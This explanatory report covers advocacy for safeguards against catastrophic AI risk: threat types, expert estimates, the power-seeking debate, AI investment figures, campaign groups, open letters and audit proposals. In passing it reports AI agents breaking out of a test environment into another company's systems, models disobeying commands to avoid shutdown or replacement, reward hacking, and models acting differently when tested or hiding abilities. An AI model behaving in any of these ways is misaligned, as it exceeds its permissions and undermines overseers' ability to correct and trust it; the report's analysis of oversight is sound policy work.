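# Advocacy for safeguards against catastrophic AI risk: who advocates, what they propose, and how they fare against investment incentives

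## What is the warning, and how much is being invested?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. University researchers, campaign groups, employees of AI companies, some heads of those companies and some legislators now advocate safeguards against it. A safeguard is any rule, check or limit meant to lower the risk, whether a company adopts it voluntarily or a law requires it. These advocates disagree about much else, including whether AI development should continue at all.

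In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. For decades few people outside philosophy and fiction had reason to care. That has changed because the best models of late 2026 solve long, multistep problems on their own and write internal code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

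### What could go wrong

Advocates have several different disasters in mind, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

Misuse means that a person or group uses an AI system to do harm they could not have done alone. The usual biological example is a terrorist who uses a model to help make a highly contagious and lethal virus. The cyber equivalent would be an attack on the software that runs a country's power grid or hospitals. Some companies already restrict who may use their strongest systems, presumably for this reason. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical work, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

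Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley, gave the example of a superintelligent system (one far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) whose owners ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

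The nearest real event was much smaller. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in what should have been an isolated environment when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack that month without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI later said its own agents were responsible and that it had realised this only after the attack.

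Extreme concentration of power is almost the opposite problem, because the AI does exactly what its owners want. A government could use it to watch and indoctrinate a whole population so thoroughly that no opposition ever forms. Past dictators depended on soldiers, officials and informers, who might refuse orders. A regime that automated those jobs would have less to fear from refusal and could in principle last indefinitely. Solving the control problem, even perfectly, would not reduce this risk and might increase it.

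### How likely experts think it is

Some of the highest estimates come from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", as AP reported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the same company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Hubinger thought the risk from existing models was low, but he was concerned about systems that improve themselves. He said Anthropic was not close to knowing how to make a superintelligent system safe. Russell, who does not run an AI company, told AP in December 2026 that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was like Russian roulette.

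These statements cannot be combined into a consensus figure because they measure different things. Amodei's number covers any very bad future, with no date, while Hubinger's covers everyone dying by about 2036. Both are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a track record.

Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The warning appeared in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. This is weaker evidence of belief than Hubinger's remark, because shareholders can sue over dangers a company leaves out, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to include them all.

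Sceptics dispute the reasoning as well as the numbers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programmed one into it. Among philosophers, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works through the leading argument for loss of control premise by premise. He takes it in the form that another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, gave it. By 2070, on Carlsmith's account:

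1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, those with the goals people would want them to have, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
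6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith states each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so the overall risk is the product of six probabilities. This partly explains why informed people can disagree widely about the overall risk even if they find each other's estimates for the individual steps reasonable. Giving every step a 90% probability produces a 53% chance of catastrophe, while giving every step 50% produces a chance of less than 2%.

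Thorstad disputes the support for steps 3 and 4. Defenders of both appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. He accepts that power is useful but argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For the argument to work, agents would have to go much further than robbery and accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a fair exchange for power.

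Thorstad grants that training can go wrong. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. But he thinks many such failures depend on the systems being very simple, and that models trained on most of human writing are much better at interpreting what people mean. He tried Russell's cancer case on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

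That last piece of evidence is thin. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what an agent does in the middle of a task, and in June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models, under some circumstances, broke laws and disobeyed direct commands to avoid being shut down or replaced. The Hugging Face break-in is similar evidence. Thorstad could fairly reply that breaking into one company is far from seeking permanent control of the world, and that nobody has shown how a system would get from one to the other. He could also point out that he claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, not that there is none. Even if he is right, his objection applies only to machines that seek power for themselves. The danger from a terrorist with a capable model, or a government with an obedient one, does not depend on instrumental convergence.

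Serious opinion ranges from putting the chance of catastrophe above one in six to holding that nobody has made the case for the risk. Advocates do not need the highest estimates to be correct. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, even a chance of a few per cent would justify a good deal of caution, provided that the caution worked and did not cost too much. Most of the practical disagreements are about those two conditions.

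### What the money buys

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer runs large amounts of data through a program and adjusts its internal numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Several laws place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take under four months.

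That arithmetic is why frontier AI is so expensive, and why so much of the money goes on physical things. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets, which here means mostly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes a breakdown that Alphabet, Google's parent, gave investors. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last from seven to 40 years. Alphabet therefore has until roughly 2032 to earn back the price of a server it bought in 2026.

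The largest builders of data centres are called hyperscalers, and the four that matter most here are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their capital expenditure is only a rough measure of investment in frontier AI, because it includes ordinary cloud computing and because the chips used to train models can also be used to run them for customers. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that most of the money goes to AI and that the four plan to spend roughly three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024.

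*679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* (2026) reports that the data company Fiscal.ai counts $357.5 billion in capex for the four companies in 2025 and $679.2 billion for 2026, a rise of 90%. The companies' own plans for 2026, which Fitzgerald added up at the end of October, total between $720 billion and $740 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from Microsoft, for which Fiscal.ai counts $115.9 billion, apparently on a narrower definition, while Fitzgerald counts $170 billion. With Fitzgerald's figure for Microsoft, the Fiscal.ai total would be $733 billion, which is within the range of the companies' plans. The 2025 figure may well be too low for the same reason, so it is safer to say that capex has nearly doubled in a year than to compare $357.5 billion with $740 billion and conclude that it has more than doubled.

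OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models, mostly rent their computing power. Their growth is usually measured by the annualised run rate, which takes revenue over a recent period, such as a quarter, a month or even a day, and extends it to twelve months. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that this is an informal figure, outside generally accepted accounting practice. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent product usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries the Wall Street Journal's report. Anthropic's latest run rate comes from its share-sale filing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), while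 OpenAI's comes from unnamed people who know the company's finances.

| Measure | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex, 2025 | $357.5 billion | Fiscal.ai, in *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* |
| Hyperscaler capex, planned for 2026, same count | $679.2 billion | Fiscal.ai, in *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* |
| Hyperscaler capex, planned for 2026, company guidance | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
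| Anthropic run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion (unaudited) | Company filing, in The Business Times |
| OpenAI run rate, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion (unaudited) | Unnamed sources, in Hindustan Times |

Revenue already earned is a useful check on the last two rows. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. That equals $40 billion a year, while the company's finance chief put the run rate at the end of that quarter close to $50 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion equals almost $68 billion a year, against a run rate of $71 billion at the end of September. Some gap is natural when sales are growing, since a run rate reflects the latest weeks. But Bloomberg also notes that the two companies have calculated revenue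 differently in the past, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the two.

The two run rates total about $131 billion, less than a fifth of what the hyperscalers plan to spend this year. The comparison gives an idea of how far spending exceeds the revenue of the best-known AI businesses, but it doesn't measure profit or loss, because the hyperscalers also earn money from cloud customers and advertising.

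Much of the future spending is already under contract. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and many of them run to 2045, Observer reports. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, nearly as much as the company's entire run rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments. These sums can't simply be added together, because Anthropic owes part of its total to Google and Amazon, which in turn spend money on chips and buildings to serve it.

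Anthropic is also the clearest example of a company that both warns about AI and raises money to build it. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. In October Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of existential risk, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. Amodei sees no contradiction because he believes a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially. That may be true as long as care and commercial success require the same decisions. The harder cases are those where they conflict, such as when a model is ready to sell but has not been shown to be safe, or when a bill would protect the public but delay returns on hundreds of billions of dollars. When advocates and investors have wanted different things, which side has prevailed, and how much of what advocates wanted happened because of their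 advocacy?

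## Who calls for safeguards?

Advocates of safeguards want different things, so they would judge their progress differently. Some want an international ban on superintelligent AI. Others would settle for a law requiring companies to test their models properly and publish the results, though supporters of a ban would consider such a law nearly useless.

### The main groups

The best-known advocates are academics. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, did much of the early work on the methods behind today's models. Stuart Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook. People listen to them partly because they helped build the technology they warn about, and none of them runs a company that sells frontier models.

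Several campaign groups want development to stop. PauseAI's American branch asks for a treaty banning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and superintelligence until someone knows how to keep them safe and under human control. It has more than 15 local groups, whose members lobby their own representatives. ControlAI approaches legislators one at a time and asks them to acknowledge the risk publicly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent about two decades on technical research before turning to public communication. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that learning to control a superintelligent system could take several decades, and that building one before then might well kill everyone.

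Other groups want regulation without a halt. Americans for Responsible Innovation has the largest advocacy team in Washington and works on present harms as well as catastrophic ones. Encode relies more on grassroots support and co-sponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has a lobbying arm that focuses on chips, including ways to verify where exported chips end up.

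These two camps overlap. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that ran out of money in 2025, wanted compulsory private audits of the most advanced models and a government office with the power to block releases. It also wanted the government to track large data centres and chip sales. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the group was not advocating a pause, but that the government should be able to impose one.

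Public positions can also be milder than private ones. About ten civil society organisations, most of them worried about catastrophic risk, sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk. According to the head of a think tank that refused to sign, they feared that officials would stop reading if it did. The choice was defensible, but officials who read the submission would not have learned what the organisations feared most.

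Company employees who speak out can lose their jobs or breach a contract. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. Heads of companies can speak more freely. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all publicly backed statements about the danger, and Amodei called for slower development in a September 2026 essay.

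Legislators took up the subject later. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to have frontier models evaluated for loss of control before release. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has also taken up the issue of superintelligence. At the state level, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, both Democrats, have written safety bills. By the middle of 2026, 39 members of Congress, 21 Democrats and 18 Republicans, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. They are still only 7% of Congress, and those who have discussed the risk may not support any safeguard against it.

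### Five public statements

Open letters are the easiest way to follow what advocates have asked for over time, because each one has a fixed text and a list of signatories.

| Date | Organiser | Demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Research on making AI beneficial, robust and controllable | More than 150 at first |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | All AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 |
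| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds, including over 100 AI professors |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public supports it | More than 700 at launch, 134,015 by June 2026 |
| July 2026 | AI company employees, as "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August |

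The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, drafted the 2015 letter so that almost anyone in the field could sign it. The letter did not require anyone to stop any work. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, wanted signatures both from people who feared superintelligence and from people like Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was maligning AI research. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who both sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, signed. A twelve-page companion document set out research problems, such as how to prove that a system does what its designers specified, how to tell whether they specified the right thing, and how to correct the system afterwards if they did not.

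The March 2023 letter was far more demanding. Published a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all labs to pause training of more powerful systems for at least six months. It also called for independent audits before training and a system for tracking large pools of computing power, and both ideas recur in later proposals. Musk, Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, called the letter sensationalist and said that it drew attention away from harms AI was already doing. Altman complained that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The labs did not pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year.

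Two months after the pause letter, Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk. The idea came from David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, who thought that a single sentence would attract broader agreement than a long letter, and it did. Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, also signed. The statement gave the risk of extinction the same priority as nuclear war, but it was easy for the head of an AI company to sign because it contained no policy and did not commit the company to delaying its next model.

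In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023 and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported the project. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities backed the call at its launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Richard Branson. The supporters' politics were unusually varied. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent on the American right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

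The institute also invited the public to sign, and by the evening of launch day it advertised more than 15,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000, and the figure of 134,015 comes from the Future of Life Institute itself. Nearly all the growth came after the well-known people had signed, so the total is better evidence of how widely the petition spread than of what experts think. The text also does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would enforce the ban until then.

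Employees of the leading developers, who had much more to lose, published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the cause had moved from sceptics and academics to co-founders and chief scientists.

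The signatories said AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people no longer understand or control the results. Because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the United States to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

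That distinction brought in people who otherwise disagree. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has long worried that hasty regulation would lock in bad rules. He signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, even though he did not know whether one would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, called the letter "softpedaling" and objected to its opening line, which says that a good future with AI "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would accept a statement from the engineers that better commutes were not guaranteed.

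In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces a breakdown of the signatures by company, with staff numbers from LinkedIn. It shows 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit (1.9%). About 4% of the combined workforce signed, and half the signatures came from Anthropic, the smallest of the three companies. The share was higher among senior researchers, thezvi notes. The remaining employees did not sign, whether from disagreement, caution or lack of interest.

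Since 2015, the Future of Life Institute has moved from calling for research to calling for a temporary pause and then an open-ended prohibition. Over the same period, company leaders have moved from acknowledging a risk to asking for the means to slow down, though neither position has required them to stop anything. Altman, for example, objected to the pause letter in 2023, but in July 2026 he told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development, according to Axios.

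### Money and staff

Most of these groups depend on a few donors who made their fortunes in technology. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a very large grant to the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Encode. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and co-founder of the institute, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported PauseAI, Encode, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Americans for Responsible Innovation received large grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

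Little of the money given to AI safety goes to lobbying. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy guessed in 2025 that donors spent about $800 million a year on AI safety, of which about $20 million, or 2.5%, paid for direct political advocacy. The guess is very rough. The estimated total ranged from $400 million to $2 billion and the share from 1% to 15%, so spending on advocacy could be anywhere between $4 million and $300 million. The guess also leaves out election spending by groups such as Public First, which started later. Tax law explains part of the imbalance. Donors cannot deduct gifts to the type of American non-profit that can lobby without limit, and many foundations cannot give to one at all.

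The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and had ten employees by January 2025. By then it had written a model law, and in under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe announced that its usual donors had declined to renew their support and that it would close within 30 days unless others stepped in. It did not raise enough from others, so it laid off most of its staff. It said that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

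Its director blamed the way donors make decisions. In later essays he argued that grantmakers in AI safety mostly come from research and are comfortable with research proposals. He counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on their teams. He also complained that they had no written criteria, so he did not know how many meetings, press mentions or amended bills they expected for the money. Without a number, he could not aim for it or tell them it was out of reach.

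His former colleague agreed that funders set the bar for advocacy too high, but also blamed the Center for hiring too fast, putting people in jobs that did not suit them and losing two of its founding team, partly over disagreements about direction. Donors had other reasons to be careful. A clumsy lobbying campaign can turn a safety measure into a partisan issue or leave a bad law in force for decades, while a wasted research grant does little harm. The Center's record in Congress does not settle the argument. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, and none of those bills passed, but that Congress passed very few bills overall.

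The director also tried to measure the imbalance between research and advocacy. He went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on American AI governance and sorted people by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups in proportion to the work they supported. He left out government employees, technical researchers and professors without a link to a policy institute. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

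He was trying to raise money for advocacy at the time, and he did not publish the list, so nobody can check his classifications without repeating the work. He also excluded his own staff of ten because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. Researchers who brief officials do some advocacy too, though he argued that they do it less often and less effectively than professional advocates. Even so, the finding would reverse only if he had misclassified many people. The field is also small, with about 500 people worldwide working on the non-technical side of AI safety in 2025, in roughly 45 organisations.

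### Do safety rules protect the big companies?

Critics explain AI companies' talk of catastrophe as a route to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Incumbents can achieve this by supporting rules whose compliance costs they can afford and their rivals cannot. If getting approval for a new model cost $10 million, Anthropic would earn that in a little over an hour at its October run rate of $81 billion, while a start-up might not have the money at all. *Position* (2024), a paper by researchers who favour regulation, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could give large, established AI companies this kind of advantage. Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, examines the same danger in safety regulation specifically.

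There is some evidence that AI companies have commercial motives for seeking safeguards. In May 2023, when OpenAI was the leader, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. He also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios. That same month Anthropic stayed out of an industry letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic said it had never advocated banning them, Willison reports, but it called for a crackdown on "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Such a crackdown might well slow down authoritarian governments, as Amodei argues, but it would also protect Anthropic's business.

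But a motive does not prove capture, and many of the advocates' demands fit the theory badly. No incumbent would benefit from a ban on superintelligence, because the incumbents say they aim to build it. Laws that apply only above 10^26 operations of training compute exempt nearly every small company. They do burden a challenger that is about to catch up with the leaders, but such a challenger has already raised a great deal of money. The companies have also lobbied to weaken binding rules, which would be odd if the rules benefited them. The theory fits best where a company proposes a licensing system that it would help to design.

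Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make almost the reverse accusation, that companies use safety work to keep regulation away. They argue that when a developer publishes its own evaluations and alignment methods, it offers officials a ready-made alternative to law, and attention shifts to voluntary standards that the industry controls. This fits the companies' behaviour rather better. A firm that wanted to shut out competitors would press for a strict law soon, while one that wanted to avoid regulation would prefer voluntary commitments and statements about the future. Company heads have signed several such statements. The argument also gives campaigners for binding law a reason to distrust their allies in the industry, but it is not evidence that the risk itself is invented.

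Some people in the movement are similarly suspicious of the donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. The suspicious wonder whether these ties explain why large funders have given so little to groups that confront AI companies. The former Center for AI Policy employee doubted that profit was the reason and thought it more likely that some funders trust the companies to behave responsibly. Tallinn's fund also gave money to PauseAI, which wants to ban the kind of system Anthropic is trying to build, and that is evidence against a simple financial motive.

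## How would developers be made to disclose and check risks?

Many of the safeguards advocates propose would let AI development continue as long as developers disclose what they find and let others check it. Amodei (2026) supports this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, test them and hold them back when something looks wrong. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to superintelligence. If he is right, disclosure and testing would mostly reveal a danger that nobody could yet remove.

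An imaginary developer, Calder, plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It can calculate this beforehand from the number of chips and the length of the run, so it knows that a law with a threshold of 10^26 will apply. The threshold identifies developers with enough computing power to be worth watching, whether or not their models are dangerous. Later, Calder's testers find that the model can guide someone with little training in biology through most of the work of making a lethal virus.

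The table shows what a typical version of each measure would require. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Measure | Before training passes 10^26 | When tests show the danger | At release and afterwards | Who checks, and what follows a failure |
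|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Calder publishes its tests and planned responses | It follows the planned response | It explains why release fits the framework | Regulator; fines |
| Incident reporting | It sets up monitoring | It discloses the result, if the law covers test results | It reports theft, escape or serious misuse within days | Government agency; fines |
| Whistleblower protection | It tells staff where they can report dangers | It may not punish anyone who reports the result | The protection continues | Courts; compensation or reinstatement |
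| Independent audit | It agrees scope and access with an auditor | It shows the auditor its evidence | It has a new review after major changes | Auditor; a critical report or, under stricter laws, no release |
| Embedded evaluators | It admits them before training starts | They examine the result and the response | They publish their findings | Evaluators; public criticism, or action by a regulator |
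| Safety case | It sets out what evidence it will need | It revises the argument to deal with the virus | It submits the case before release and updates it | Regulator; no release |
| Liability | Nothing yet | It keeps records that a court may want | It pays for harm | Courts; damages, up to what Calder owns |
| Compulsory insurance | It buys cover | It tells the insurer, which may raise the price or add conditions | The insurer pays claims up to a limit | Insurer and regulator; no cover, no release |
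| Safety spending quota | It spends a fixed share of its research budget on safety | No change | No change | Accountants and regulator; a levy on any shortfall |

### Making developers speak up

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety frameworks. Each sets levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards and names the body that decides what happens next (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Under such a framework, Calder might have to hold its model back until it had filters to block questions about viruses and better protection against theft.

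The obvious weakness is that each company writes its own framework. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals let a developer lower the required safeguards if another developer passes the same threshold without them. A law can fine a developer for breaking the rules it published, but that also gives developers a reason to publish vaguer rules.

Mengesha mainly objects that the frameworks concentrate on prevention and include little about how everyone should respond if it fails. Cloud companies, hospitals and government agencies would have to work out their response during the emergency if thieves copied Calder's model. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which they would all file plans in advance, stating what would make them act and what they would then do. They could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. This would be useful preparation, though companies may resist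 committing money and staff to disasters that might never happen.

A law that covers only incidents might let Calder keep its test result quiet. The result is not an incident in the ordinary sense, because nobody has been hurt and the model only did what the testers asked. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers disclose test results and risks as well as incidents, and keep doing so over time.

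SB 53, a Californian transparency law, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline doesn't start until the developer notices the incident, and OpenAI realised only after the attack that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A developer with poor monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents than a careful one, and so look safer. Auditors would therefore have to check how a company looks for incidents as well as which ones it reports.

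Whistleblower protection matters most if Calder's managers call the virus result inconclusive, since only its staff would know otherwise. A typical law would cancel contract terms that silence employees, forbid retaliation and name an agency that employees can report to. It can also matter whom the law allows employees to tell. Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A law that protected only reports to a government agency would probably not have covered those conversations, but protecting disclosure to anyone would make it hard for companies to keep dangerous information secret, including instructions for making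 a virus.

### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic backed several state laws on transparency, but in June 2026 Amodei wrote that such measures were not enough. He argued that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could disrupt the financial system and critical infrastructure. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted qualified outsiders to conduct compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to aircraft, which must pass an inspection before they carry passengers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough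 money and access.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to look beyond a company's finished models to its training methods, security, records of decisions and use of computing power, and to interview its staff. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is about the best that companies offer now, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon move to the second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception. If Calder passed an audit today, it would therefore mean little more than that the auditors had found no problems in what Calder showed them.

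Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since an update to a model can make a report misleading within days. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from compulsory audits, so their admission that the best audits are not yet possible is more persuasive.

Even with good access, tests can miss dangers. Calder's testers found the danger, but if they had found nothing, they would not have known whether the model lacked the ability or they had failed to bring it out. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing a model just before release is not enough. The other reasons are that a model can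 do harm while only its developer is using it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face case supports it, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, and a check on the finished product would have come too late to prevent that.

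Embedded evaluators, the first step in the plan Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, are meant to deal with this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would report incidents, examine how companies train models and check whether staff follow the safety practices their company claims. At Calder, they could compare the model's behaviour at different stages of training, ask the testers what they had seen and find out whether the new filters covered every copy of the model. They could still miss a model that hides its abilities, but they would have more evidence than its answers in a test.

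In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less access than employees have.

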